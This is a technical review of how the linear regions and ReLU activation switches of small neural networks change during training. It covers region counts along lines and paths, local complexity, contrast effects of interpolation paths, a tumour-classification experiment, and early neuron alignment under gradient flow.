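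At initialization, the number of linear regions was very close to the number of units, whatever the architecture. It fell slightly within the first half epoch, then rose over the rest of the 20 epochs, but never moved far from its starting value. The paper gives no batch size, but if it was 128, as in the second study, half an epoch is about 234 steps.

The regions are counted along infinite lines, where every first-layer unit switches exactly once because its preactivation changes at a constant rate and must reach zero somewhere. The first layer therefore contributes the same number of switches at every checkpoint, and the whole dip comes from the deeper layers. On a path between two images, the first layer's contribution can also change, because a switch can move past either end of the path and no longer be counted.

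The lines also pass through an unusual part of the input space, near the black image. The initial biases have a standard deviation of only 0.001, while a first-layer unit's weighted sum for a digit is typically around 0.5 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Half of the first-layer switches therefore lie in about the first 0.2% of the distance from the black image to the digit. At initialization, the count mostly reflects regions close to black, and a single Adam step can change a bias by as much as its initial size. A dip in the count on these lines does not necessarily mean that a path from a 3 to an 8 also has fewer switches.

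Two other measurements make it unlikely that the dip is only an effect of the black image. In one, they drew all the regions in a plane through three training images, a 0, a 1 and a 2, for a network with three layers of 64 units. The regions first grew and then shrank. In the other, they measured how far an input is from the nearest boundary:

$$\text{distance} = \min_{\text{units}} \frac{|\text{preactivation}|}{\lVert\text{gradient of the preactivation}\rVert} .$$

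The experiments used 10,000 random points with the same average and variance in each pixel as the training images, and results were averaged over 12 runs. Actual training and test images gave similar results. For a network with $N$ units, the average distance stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout training. With 192 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. For comparison, two MNIST digits are typically about 10 apart if pixels run from 0 to 1. The distance rose quickly at first and then fell more slowly, as expected if regions expand and then contract.

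In a network with four layers of 16 units, the distances behind this average ranged over many orders of magnitude. Their distribution looked much the same after 1 and 20 epochs as it had at initialization, so the early expansion was only a slight shift towards larger regions.

Earlier work had found that networks learn general patterns first and memorize individual examples later. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that large regions suit learning general patterns, while small regions fitted around single images suit memorization. They say that more experiments and theory are needed to test this.

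### Testing the memorization explanation

In their second study, Hanin and Rolnick forced a network to memorize by replacing a fraction of the MNIST labels with random ones, which it could only learn image by image. The network had three layers of 32 units, so their theory predicted about 96 regions on a line. The theoretical maximum is $33^3$, or 35,937. They averaged the region counts over 100 lines at each checkpoint and repeated the training 40 times.

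Networks that had more random labels to memorize ended up with only slightly more regions. The count never changed by more than a small factor from its initial value. The result was similar when networks of the same size were trained for 2,000 epochs to memorize random labels for points in a plane. The predicted number of regions was $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$, and the count rose with the amount of memorization until the task became too hard and training failed. Changing the learning rate made little difference.

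The direction of the effect fits the memorization explanation, but the effect is small and leaves most of the question open. The number of regions also rebounds when all the labels are correct and the network classifies test images well. The same study found the rebound again in planes through the black image and two training images, with ten runs for each architecture. Memorization can add regions, but it may not be the reason they increase in ordinary training. A network that has already learned the general patterns may also need more regions to fit unusual digits or to separate similar ones.

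### Counting boundaries around a single image

The total number of boundaries along a line can stay constant while the boundaries move. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, instead measured local complexity, the density of boundaries near particular images. They estimate it in four steps.

1. Choose an image and 25 random directions at right angles to one another.
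2. Take a small step of length $r$ forwards and backwards in each direction, which gives 50 slightly altered images. In most of their experiments $r$ is 0.005.
3. Run all 50 through the network.
4. In each layer, count the units that are on for some of the 50 and off for others.

With a single direction, this method would compute the Hamming distance between the activation patterns at the two ends of a very short path. Like that distance, it misses a unit that switches on and off again between the points. It is also less reliable in deep layers if $r$ is large, because the earlier layers distort the neighbourhood. To check the method, Humayun and colleagues counted regions exactly on small two-dimensional slices around 500 training images at 20 checkpoints. The curve of exact counts had a similar shape to the curve the method produced.

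Their main MNIST experiment is very different from Hanin and Rolnick's. The network has four layers and a width of 200, and it is trained on only 1,000 images for 100,000 steps, which is 20,000 epochs at a batch size of 200.

Local complexity around the training images falls after initialization, rises, and then falls again. The second fall begins after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 epochs. At about the same time, the network starts to classify adversarial images correctly, long after learning to classify ordinary test images. The paper relates this delay to grokking, in which a network starts to generalize well only long after fitting its training data.

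The first fall is the least consistent of the three phases. Humayun and colleagues do not see it when they multiply the initial weights and biases by eight, and batch normalization also removes it. In narrow networks it is too small to see because local complexity starts low.

The rise gives better evidence about memorization than the counts along lines do. In an earlier version of the work, *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* (2023), adding training images gradually removed the rise when the labels were correct, but made it longer and higher when they were random. One would expect this if boundaries gather around images that the network has to learn one by one.

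In the same MNIST experiments, however, accuracy on both training and test images peaks during the first fall, before the rise begins, so the network doesn't need the extra boundaries to get the training labels right. In the CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy peaks during the rise. If the rise reflects memorization in both cases, the rise in the MNIST networks must involve a change that accuracy doesn't measure, such as more extreme outputs for individual training images.

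### Where the boundaries go late in training

During the second fall, local complexity drops around training images, test images and even random points. To find where the boundaries between linear regions had moved, Humayun and colleagues computed all of them exactly in a plane through three training images. Late in training, many were close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, which left large regions around the images.

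In a network that started with enlarged weights, two windows near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions after about 95,000 steps. Two windows of the same size further away still contained 33,273 and 32,018, so the density was about three to four times higher near the boundary.

In a six-layer network, units in the deeper layers took part in the movement more than those in the first layers. This makes sense because the first layer's boundaries are flat and can't bend to follow a curved decision boundary. It also means a switch count summed over all layers could obscure the movement. On a path between two digits of different classes, switches from the deeper layers should cluster around the point where the path crosses from one class to the other.

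The region boundaries move toward the decision boundary far too late to explain how features first form, because the network has already been classifying digits well for thousands of steps. This movement also doesn't always happen. It is weaker with batch normalization, which keeps region boundaries close to the training data, and in a large classifier of photographs, local complexity kept rising throughout the recorded training. Humayun and colleagues explain why a classifier might benefit from having region boundaries near the decision boundary, because its output must change most sharply there. They don't know why the boundaries move there so late, and they say that a theory of the whole pattern is lacking.

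### A formal definition of local complexity

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, supply some of the missing theory. A boundary is infinitely thin, so a given image almost never lies exactly on one. They solve this by adding a little Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every bias, which blurs each boundary into a band. The density at an image $x$ is the expected area of boundary inside a tiny ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$, divided by the ball's volume:

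$$f(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to0} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{area of boundary inside } B_\varepsilon(x)\big]}{\text{volume of } B_\varepsilon(x)} .$$

In an input space of 784 dimensions, "area" means 783-dimensional volume. The network's local complexity is the average of $f(x)$ over the data.

They then show that it is a sum over hidden units:

$$\mathrm{LC} \approx \sum_u \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert\nabla z_u(x)\rVert\;\varphi_\sigma(z_u(x))\;g_u(x)\,\big] .$$

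Here $z_u$ is the unit's preactivation, $\varphi_\sigma$ is the Gaussian density of the noise, and $g_u$ is 1 if the unit can affect the output at $x$ and 0 if inactive later units block every path to the output. A unit adds a lot if its preactivation is close to zero and changes rapidly with the image. This is the same combination of slope and bias density as in Hanin and Rolnick's proof, but evaluated near the data for a particular network.

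Because the noise has a fixed size, this measure depends on the size of the weights. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a first-layer unit with a gradient of length 1 and a preactivation of 0.1 contributes about 1.08. Doubling the unit's weights and bias does not move its boundary, but the contribution drops to about 0.005 because the noise is now much less likely to move the boundary to the image. For an image on the boundary, the contribution would double. Since weights change size during training, local complexity in this sense can rise or fall without any boundary moving. The count that Humayun and colleagues use does not have this problem, since it depends only on which units are on.

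Patel and Montúfar prove several bounds that connect local complexity to other properties of a network:

- **Rank.** The local rank of a layer is the average number of independent directions in which its preactivations change as the image changes. If the local ranks are low and the gradients are bounded, local complexity is limited too.
- **Slope of the output.** Local complexity is at least as large as a quantity that grows with the average steepness of the output near the data. Low local complexity therefore tends to mean a flatter output, which makes adversarial images harder to find. How strong the guarantee is depends on how much the later layers can amplify a change.
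- **Size of the weights.** The smallest weights that could produce the same function set an upper limit on local complexity. This gives one reason why weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, might reduce it.
- **Lazy training.** In a network with one hidden layer, local complexity changes little if the weights and biases stay close to their initial values.

These results restrict what can happen but don't predict the curves. A lower ceiling late in training is compatible with a fall in local complexity but doesn't require one, and none of the bounds implies that it should fall, rise and fall again. Patel and Montúfar describe the training dynamics as an open problem.

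They also repeated the late part of the experiment, using 1,000 MNIST images and a network with four layers of 200 units. Local complexity dropped late in training while accuracy on adversarial images improved, both with the standard initial weights and with initial weights two and three times as large. The steepness of the output fell with local complexity when the initial weights were large, but sometimes rose with standard weights. Their estimates suggest that the bound still held in these cases because the later layers had begun to amplify changes more. This 2025 study therefore supports the late fall in local complexity but casts doubt on how well a flatter output explains it.

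### Are the early dips the same phenomenon?

Both groups report that the number of linear regions falls early in training and then rises, but their experiments differ in nearly every other respect, so these may not be the same result.

| | Regions on a line | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Hanin and Rolnick | Humayun and colleagues |
| Where they count | An infinite line through the black image and a digit | A small neighbourhood of each image |
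| Training data | MNIST | 1,000 MNIST images |
| Length of training | 20 epochs, about 9,400 steps with batches of 128 | 20,000 epochs, 100,000 steps |
| Early fall | Slight, within half an epoch | Absent with enlarged initial weights or batch normalization |
| Afterwards | A rise | A rise, then a fall from about step 10,000 |

Some of the apparent conflicts have simple explanations. Hanin and Rolnick didn't report a second fall, but they stopped training at about the step where Humayun and colleagues saw one begin. The number of regions can also stay roughly constant, as Hanin and Rolnick concluded, while the boundaries move a lot, because a boundary that moves away from the digits may still cross the same infinite line.

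The way regions are counted may also explain why narrow networks show no dip. Based on Hanin and Rolnick's distances, the nearest boundary in a network with three layers of 20 units is on average at least $0.4/60 \approx 0.007$ away. A neighbourhood with a radius of 0.005 will often contain no boundary, and a count that starts near zero cannot fall much. A long line through the same network's input space crosses about 60 regions, so a dip can show. For small classifiers, this favours counting along whole paths or using a larger radius.

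Hanin and Rolnick's distance measurement is the strongest reason to connect the early falls. It is local, like local complexity, and it indicates that the regions expanded early in training in the same experiments where the count along lines dipped. A common cause is plausible. For instance, many units may turn towards a few shared directions in the first steps, leaving fewer distinct boundaries near the data.

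When the initial weights are multiplied by eight, local complexity rises from early in training instead of falling first. This suggests that the way training moves the units matters more than the partition it starts from. If the biases were zero, scaling the weights would leave every boundary where it was. With small biases, scaling changes the starting partition, but the network still has the same number of units to place boundaries with.

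There is less reason to think the rises share a cause. The rise in local complexity gradually disappeared as the number of correctly labelled images grew, yet Hanin and Rolnick saw a rebound in ordinary MNIST training. If they used all 60,000 images, memorization of a small training set can't explain both. The rise in local complexity may reflect boundaries gathering around individual images, while the rebound may reflect deeper units switching more often along a long line.

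Measuring the same checkpoints in both ways would help to settle whether the early falls have one cause. A researcher could train one set of networks on 1,000 and on 60,000 images, saving checkpoints densely over the first few hundred steps. For each checkpoint, they could record the switches layer by layer, on infinite lines through black and on paths between images, and measure local complexity at several radii. If the falls have one cause, they should begin at about the same step and shrink together when the initial weights are larger.

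## How paths within a class differ from paths between classes

Özkan and Hirsch reported in September 2026 that training small networks to classify breast tumours reduces the number of switches by nearly a quarter on paths between tumours of the same class and increases it by almost a fifth on paths between classes. But paths between classes have more switches even before training, because inputs from different classes tend to lie further apart. To separate the effect of training from the effect of distance, a researcher needs to know what else changes along a path.

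### What a straight blend does to contrast

An image's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, which works as a rough measure of contrast. The cosine similarity of two images measures how much their bright pixels overlap. It is 1 if one image is a brighter or dimmer copy of the other, and 0 if no pixel is bright in both. If two images have the same norm $r$ and cosine similarity $c$, the blend at the midpoint has norm

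$$\left\lVert \tfrac12 (x_0 + x_1) \right\rVert = r\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} .$$

For $c = 0.4$ this is about $0.84r$, so the image loses 16% of its contrast by the middle of the path. For $c = 0.6$ it loses 11%. Two images of the same digit usually overlap more than images of different digits, so paths between classes usually lose more contrast.

In a network without biases, dimming an image by 16% shrinks every preactivation and logit by 16% and doesn't turn any units on or off. With biases, dimming can also switch units. A logit profile that dips in the middle may therefore be due only to the dimming. Rescaling the midpoint to norm $r$ and rerunning the network would test this.

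The midpoint is also an overlay of two images, unlike anything in the training set. Even when both images have the same label, the network may assign the blends to another class. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), the vast majority of straight paths between random validation images from one class region stayed in that region, but the paper also illustrates a path that crosses four others. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) tested the line between every pair of correctly classified test images of ships and found that 11% of the lines left the ship class. *Neural Expansion* (2026) followed lines from training images of a 6 to test images of a 6 in a fully connected MNIST network. The predicted class stayed 6 along some lines and changed several times along others.

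"Within class" describes only the two endpoints of a path. A within-class path that leaves its class and returns crosses the decision boundary at least twice, so it makes sense to count such paths separately.

### Arcs, ellipses and planes

Other paths avoid the dip in contrast, but they introduce different distortions. The table compares the halfway points for images with equal norms and a cosine similarity of 0.4 between every pair.

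| Path | Norm halfway | Picture halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line between two images | $0.84r$ | Both images at 50% strength |
| Arc used by Raghu and colleagues | $1.18r$ | Both images at 71% |
| Arc of constant norm | $r$ | Both images at 60% |
| Ellipse through three images | $r$ | Two images at 67%, minus 33% of the third |
| Line from black to one image | $0.50r$ | One image at 50% |

The arcs of Raghu and colleagues keep the norm constant only if the two images don't overlap at all. For overlapping digits they brighten the middle of the path, by a factor of $\sqrt{1+c}$. An arc that keeps the norm constant for any two images of equal norm needs the angle $\theta$ between them, where $\cos\theta = c$:

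$$x(t) = \frac{\sin\big((1-t)\theta\big)\,x_0 + \sin(t\theta)\,x_1}{\sin\theta} .$$

The straight line and the two arcs pass through the same blends of the two images at different levels of contrast. In a network without biases, the same ReLUs therefore switch on or off in the same order along all three paths. If the number of switches differs between the paths in a network with biases, contrast is the reason. Running all three on the same pairs of images takes little compute and shows how much contrast affects the count.

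*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) used closed ellipses through three training images. All images were normalized to the same norm, so contrast stays constant along the ellipse when the three images are equally similar. However, the blends between any two of the digits contain a faint negative image of the third. The paper also used a path through horizontally shifted copies of one digit, blending each copy into the next. These blends are much closer to real images, but such a path can't connect two different digits.

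On lines from black to a digit, which Hanin and Rolnick used, only the contrast changes.

A plane through three images contains the straight lines between them and the ellipse. It can show whether a path narrowly misses a large region or runs along a boundary, which a count along a single line can't. Novak and colleagues drew such a plane for a 15-layer network. After training, the last hidden layer's boundaries were sparser around the three training images. But a plane takes much more computing than a line, and it still covers only two of 784 dimensions.

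### Paths through a generator's latent space

A generative model can replace the overlaid digits with more plausible images. An autoencoder, for example, has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. A researcher encodes two images, decodes points along the straight line between their codes, and runs the classifier on the decoded images. If the decoder works well, strokes move and bend along the path instead of fading, and the contrast stays closer to that of real digits.

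The generator also affects where switches occur along the path, because equal steps between codes don't produce equal changes in the image. The picture may barely change for half the path and then turn from a 3 into an 8 in a short stretch, and switches would bunch up there whatever the classifier had learned. Plotting switches against the distance travelled in pixel space, instead of against $t$, removes this effect. The path can also be much longer in pixel space than the straight line, so it may cross more boundaries.

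The ends of the path also change, because the decoder reproduces each original image only approximately. If the copy is blurred, the classifier's activation pattern for it may differ from the pattern for the real image.

A generator trained on digits may arrange its codes by digit, which is the most serious problem for comparing paths within and between classes. Paths within a class would then be short and smooth, while paths between classes might pass through a third digit. Even a classifier with random weights would show a difference between the two groups. Researchers should therefore measure the same decoded paths at every checkpoint, including the initialization, to keep the generator's contribution constant.

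Exact measurement is still possible if the decoder is a ReLU network with an affine output layer. The decoder and classifier then form one larger ReLU network, and the layer-by-layer method finds every switch along the line between the codes. Some kinks in the logit profile come from the decoder's units, so the researcher has to record which network each switch belongs to. Many decoders end with a function that squeezes pixel values into the range from 0 to 1. This curves the pixel path, so a researcher would have to sample points along it instead.

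### Predicting the count in an untrained network

For straight lines, Özkan and Hirsch derived a formula for the number of switches to expect before training. It needs three numbers to describe the path. The first, $q$, is the offset, the distance from the all-zero input to the nearest point on the infinite line through the two inputs. The other two, $s_0$ and $s_1$, are the positions of the two inputs along that line, measured from the nearest point. The length of the path is $s_1 - s_0$. In layer $\ell$, with $n_\ell$ units, the expected number of switches is approximately

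$$\frac{n_\ell}{\pi}\left[\arctan\frac{s_1}{k_\ell} - \arctan\frac{s_0}{k_\ell}\right], \qquad k_\ell = \sqrt{q^2 + \frac{A_\ell}{B_\ell}} .$$

At an input $x$, a preactivation in layer $\ell$ has a variance of about $A_\ell + B_\ell\lVert x\rVert^2$, where $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ describe the random weights and biases, and $A_\ell$ is the part that comes from the biases. The formula is exact for the first layer, and for later layers it becomes more accurate as the layers get wider.

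The difference between the two arctangents is an angle. It is the angle that the path would span for an observer at distance $k_\ell$ from the line. Without biases, $k_\ell$ equals $q$ and the observer stands at the all-zero input, so the formula reduces to a simple rule:

$$\text{expected share of units that switch} = \frac{\text{angle between the two inputs}}{180^\circ} .$$

In the first layer, this happens because the boundary of a unit without a bias passes through the all-zero input in a random direction. The chance that the boundary falls between two inputs is therefore proportional to the angle between them.

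The share of units that switch therefore depends on both the path's length and its offset. A path of length 10 centred on its nearest point to the all-zero input spans 90° if its offset is 5, so about half the units switch. At an offset of 10, it spans 53° and the share drops to 30%. As a line becomes infinitely long, the angle approaches 180° and the expected count approaches one switch per unit, as Hanin and Rolnick found for infinite lines at initialization.

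For two images of equal norm, the offset is the norm of the midpoint, so the formula directly includes the dip in contrast. The angle between the images is 53° at a cosine similarity of 0.6 and 66° at 0.4. If those were typical values within and between classes, an untrained network would have about 25% more switches on paths between classes than on paths within a class. A researcher who looked only at the final network could easily mistake this difference for something the network had learned.

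Biases slightly lower the number of switches. Two random points in 30 dimensions are roughly at right angles, so in a network with two layers of 128 units the simple rule gives 128 switches. The full formula, which accounts for biases, gives 121.9, and Özkan and Hirsch measured 121.6 on average.

### The tumour experiment

The main experiment used the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which describe 212 malignant and 357 benign tumours. The inputs are 30 measurements of cell nuclei from digitized images, with each measurement rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The main network has two hidden layers of 64 units and a single output that separates malignant from benign.

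Özkan and Hirsch split the data into training and test sets in ten ways and trained five networks with different seeds on each split, for 50 networks in total. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.003 for 300 epochs, and the networks classified 97% of test cases correctly on average. All the tumour paths joined test cases. Within each split, they used the same paths for every seed, both before and after training, so a change in the count couldn't come from choosing different pairs. They calculated the exact locations of the switches instead of using a grid. For a control path, they drew two random points, unrelated to any tumour, from a distribution with the same mean and spread as the rescaled measurements.

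Before training, paths within the malignant class averaged 46.5 switches (47.1 predicted), and paths between classes averaged 70.6 (71.0 predicted). Between-class paths therefore already had about 50% more switches than within-malignant paths.

The table gives the changes in the total count, and in each layer of a second network with three layers of 64 units.

| Path | Two-layer network | Three-layer network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
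|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within malignant | −24.1% | −27.3% | −7.7% | −27.1% | −48.5% |
| Within benign | −22.5% | −25.9% | −7.6% | −26.1% | −45.1% |
| Between classes | +18.6% | +15.5% | +7.6% | +10.1% | +30.5% |
| Control | −4.3% | −9.2% | 0.0% | −10.4% | −17.7% |

For the two-layer network, the standard deviation across the 50 combinations was 5 to 8 percentage points on the tumour paths and 1.8 on the control. On each of the three kinds of tumour path, the change had the same sign in all 50 combinations. Neither the initial distances nor a general rise or fall in the number of switches can explain the opposite changes, because they occurred on fixed paths within the same networks.

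The first layer is the easiest to interpret because a first-layer unit switches along a straight line only if its boundary separates the two ends. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) illustrates this for a network with one hidden layer. The first-layer changes therefore mean that fewer boundaries separate two malignant tumours and more separate a malignant tumour from a benign one.

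The effect probably compounds in deeper layers. If the first layer's outputs for two malignant tumours become more alike, the second layer's preactivations change less along the path between them, and fewer cross zero. The third layer then receives even more similar inputs. But a deeper unit can also switch and then switch back, and without the Hamming distances, the total switch counts don't show whether the switches that disappeared were lasting or reversed.

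*Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis that, during training, the network's linear maps become more similar for two inputs of the same class and less similar for inputs of different classes. Fewer ReLU switches along paths within a class are consistent with this hypothesis but don't establish it. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) found practical training settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 where the density of linear regions along a path didn't reliably indicate how nonlinear the network was.

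The totals also don't show where on the path the new switches lie. They might cluster around the point where the predicted class changes, as the late boundaries do in the networks of Humayun and colleagues, or they might spread along the whole path.

### How much the control rules out

The flat first-layer count on the control paths is weaker evidence than it seems. For random points spread equally in all directions, the distribution of a unit's weighted sum depends on the length of its weight vector but not on its direction. A unit with a small bias is therefore on for about half the points and separates about half the pairs, whatever pattern it responds to. Training could turn every first-layer unit towards a pattern in the tumour data without changing the control count. The result does show that the biases stayed small relative to the weights.

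The control is more informative in deeper layers, where the count falls, so part of the within-class drop may belong to this wider decline. In an exploratory run with three layers of 128 units, on a single split, the control lost 14.9%, within-class paths lost about 25%, and between-class paths gained 5.9%. The order of the groups was the same, but the gain between classes was much smaller. Özkan and Hirsch use the control only for comparison and do not treat subtracting it as a correction. They also acknowledge that its geometry differs from that of the tumour paths.

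The size of the effect also depends on the initial biases. Raising the bias variance from 0.1 to 1 shrank the within-class drop to between 4 and 11% and increased the between-class gain to between 34 and 41%. The within-class change was still a drop, and the between-class change still a gain, for all three bias variances tested, with 100, 300 or 1,000 epochs of training.

The data are the greater limitation. All ten splits divide the same 569 tumours, so the spread across them doesn't indicate how much the result would vary on other datasets. The inputs are also measurements, not pixels. The midpoint between two cell sizes is another possible cell size, whereas the midpoint between two images of a handwritten 3 usually looks like one 3 laid over another. If training simplifies the network mainly around realistic inputs, it may remove fewer switches from within-class paths on digits than on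 tumours.

### Three hundred epochs in 300 steps

Özkan and Hirsch trained on the full batch, so each epoch was one gradient step. Their 300 epochs amount to less than a third of the first MNIST epoch with batches of 64. In a separate run on one split, they followed the two-layer network through training, averaging over 20 seeds and 200 paths of each kind:

| Gradient steps | Within malignant | Within benign | Between classes | Control |
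|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 70.7 | 60.5 |
| 20 | 38.7 | 40.4 | 79.7 | 59.3 |
| 100 | 34.9 | 36.8 | 84.2 | 58.4 |
| 300 | 34.0 | 35.8 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| 600 | 33.7 | 35.4 | 86.1 | 58.5 |

More than half of the total change on each kind of tumour path happened within the first 20 steps.

However, the 20 steps can't be converted into a number of MNIST steps. Each full-batch step used all of the roughly 400 training cases, so after 300 steps the network had trained on every case 300 times. After 300 steps with batches of 64, an MNIST network has trained on less than a third of its images. The tumour networks could in principle have begun to memorize individual cases, which an MNIST network can hardly do that early. The tumour networks' learning rate was also three times the one in Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST experiment, and separating two classes is easier than separating ten.

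These counts also suggest why a single average can look stable during training. In an equal mix of within-malignant and between-class paths, the average would rise from 58.2 to 59.8 switches over 300 steps, or less than 3%, even though the within-malignant count would fall by about 26% and the between-class count would rise by about 21%.

### The evidence from digit images

Novak and colleagues came closest to a comparison by class on MNIST. They trained 128 networks, each with 20 layers of 200 units, and counted switches along ellipses through three training images of the same digit, ellipses through three different digits, and random ellipses. Switches were denser between different digits than between images of the same digit. Density also dropped near each training image but was uniform along the random ellipses.

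They report this comparison only for trained networks, so the larger angles between different digits could partly explain the gap between the two kinds of ellipse. The drop near the training images is harder to attribute to geometry, because their networks had no biases, and an untrained network without biases should have about the same density of switches all the way round if contrast stays roughly constant.

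Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, looked for units that switch back. They followed the Hamming distance from the starting pattern along straight lines between MNIST test images and defined a folding measure,

$$\chi = 1 - \frac{\text{largest Hamming distance from the start}}{\text{total number of switches}} .$$

The measure $\chi$ is zero if no unit switches back. In the earlier example with four hidden units, the distance from the start reaches three and the path has four switches, so $\chi = 0.25$. After 30 epochs, 35% of paths between digits showed folding in networks with two layers of 30 units, compared with 97% in networks with two layers of 300 units.

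Pairs within a class and pairs from different classes gave qualitatively similar results. This doesn't contradict the tumour experiment, because $\chi$ is a ratio and can stay the same while the number of switches rises or falls. The true shares of folded paths may be higher than measured, because Lewandowski and colleagues may have taken too few samples along each line. They sampled at equal intervals and argued that they needed no more samples than the network has hidden units, but a line can cross more regions than there are units when units switch repeatedly.

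Neither experiment tracked the difference between classes through early training. A short search of preprints found no separate switch counts for within-class and between-class paths during the first epochs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) or CIFAR-10, though some may exist. It is therefore unclear whether the tumour result holds for images at that stage.

Two studies that did not separate inputs by class indicate when in training to look for these differences. *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training* (Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl, 2021) recorded the activation patterns of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 after each of the first 3,000 steps. Most patterns present at initialization disappeared within a few steps, except in some layers of networks with skip connections, which pass a layer's input on unchanged alongside its output. The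 lower layers usually settled first. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) tracked fixed validation examples in several kinds of network, including small fully connected ones for MNIST and for the same tumour data. Across its experiments, changes in the activation patterns died down about three times earlier than changes in the weights.

An MNIST version of the tumour experiment would therefore need checkpoints from the first few steps onwards. It could also remove the initial difference between the groups by matching each within-class pair with a between-class pair that has the same norms and angle. This is possible because some 4s are closer to a particular 9 than to another 4. The arctangent formula predicts the same number of switches for both matched pairs at step 0, so a gap that opens consistently across many matches would have to come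 from training.

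## How single neurons form features in the first epochs

Training changes the switches on a path by changing the weights of individual hidden units (neurons). In a network with one hidden layer, the rule for these changes is short enough to derive in full. If the initial weights are small, it predicts that units first turn towards a few shared directions while the loss barely falls, and only then grow. A switch count captures only part of this process, because a switch's position doesn't depend on the size of the unit's weights.

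### The update for one unit

Consider a classifier that separates 3s from 8s with one hidden layer and a single output,

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x + b_j) .$$

Unit $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and outgoing weight $a_j$. The label $y$ is 1 for an 8 and 0 for a 3, and the probability of an 8 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. The slope of the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) with respect to $f$ is $p - y$, so the error $e = y - p$ gives the direction and strength of an image's effect on the output during training.

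A small change $\delta w$ in a unit's weights changes $f(x)$ by $a\,\delta w\cdot x$ if the unit is on, and by nothing if it is off. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. It moves the weights according to

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = a\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i:\ \text{unit on}} e_i\,x_i ,$$

where $\tau$ is training time and $n$ is the number of training images. The weight vector moves by its outgoing weight times the average of error times image, where images that leave the unit off count as zero. The bias follows the same rule with the number 1 in place of the image. The outgoing weight changes by the average of the error times the unit's own output.

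If the network starts with small weights, its first outputs are close to zero and every probability is close to one half. The errors are then about +½ for each 8 and −½ for each 3, which gives

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} \approx \frac{a}{2n}\Big(\sum_{\text{active 8s}} x \;-\; \sum_{\text{active 3s}} x\Big) .$$

A unit with a positive outgoing weight therefore moves towards the sum of the 8s that activate it minus the sum of the 3s that do. A unit with a negative outgoing weight moves the opposite way. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) derives the same direction for a network with two outputs.

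In a two-pixel example, a unit has weights (1, −1), zero bias and a positive outgoing weight. Only two training images turn it on: (1, 0.5) with label 1, and (0.5, 0) with label 0. Their difference is (0.5, 0.5), so both weights rise at the same rate. The bias doesn't move at first because the two errors cancel.

With ten digits, a unit has ten outgoing weights and every probability starts near one tenth. The same calculation gives

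$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} \approx \frac1n\sum_{i:\ \text{unit on}} \big(a_{\text{digit}(i)} - \bar a\big)\,x_i ,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the unit's ten outgoing weights. The unit moves towards images of the digits whose outgoing weights are above that average and away from the others. Since the initial outgoing weights are random, its first direction is a random mixture of the ten digits, and there is no reason for it to separate one digit cleanly from the rest.

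The rule also suggests that early features are blurred templates covering the whole picture, since each is a difference of summed images. A loop or a stroke can affect the template only by changing the sum, so a stroke that appears in a different place in every image has little effect. Pinson expands the errors in powers of the output and finds that the averages of the active images matter first, then their variances. Finer statistics begin to matter as the loss falls and can change the direction of the unit's weights again.

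### Why units turn before they grow

To see how direction and size change separately, write $w = r\,u$, where $r$ is the length of the weight vector and $u$ is its direction. Let $g$ be the average of error times image in the update rule. If we treat the bias as a weight on an extra pixel that always equals 1, the rule splits into

$$\frac{dr}{d\tau} = a\,(g\cdot u), \qquad \frac{du}{d\tau} = \frac{a}{r}\,\big[\,g - (g\cdot u)\,u\,\big] .$$

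Theorists often start from balanced weights, where $|a| = r$ for every unit, because gradient flow preserves this balance. The turning rate then doesn't depend on $r$, while the growth rate is proportional to $r$. A unit of length 0.001 turns as fast as a unit of length 1 but lengthens a thousand times more slowly. While all the units are small, their directions can change completely with hardly any change in the output or the loss.

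Once a unit points along $g$, its length grows exponentially, and growing from $r_0$ to 1 takes a time of $\ln(1/r_0)/\lVert g\rVert$. This is $4.6/\lVert g\rVert$ from a length of 0.01 and $6.9/\lVert g\rVert$ from 0.001, so the smaller start gives the units 50% more time to align before the loss falls.

The target direction can change while the unit turns, because images enter and leave the unit's active set. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, prove that in the limit of tiny initial weights and steps, the units converge to a finite set of directions that depends on the training data and not on the number of units.

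The limit does not establish whether the units finish turning before the loss starts to fall. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) bounds how long the turning takes when any two images have a positive cosine similarity if they are from the same class and a negative one if they are not. The bound is proportional to $\log n/\sqrt\mu$, where $\mu$ measures how well separated the classes are. By then, each unit with a positive outgoing weight is either on for every image with a positive label and off for all the others, or off for every training image. If such a unit started out on for at least one positive image, it ends up on for all of them. Units with negative outgoing weights do the same with the other class.

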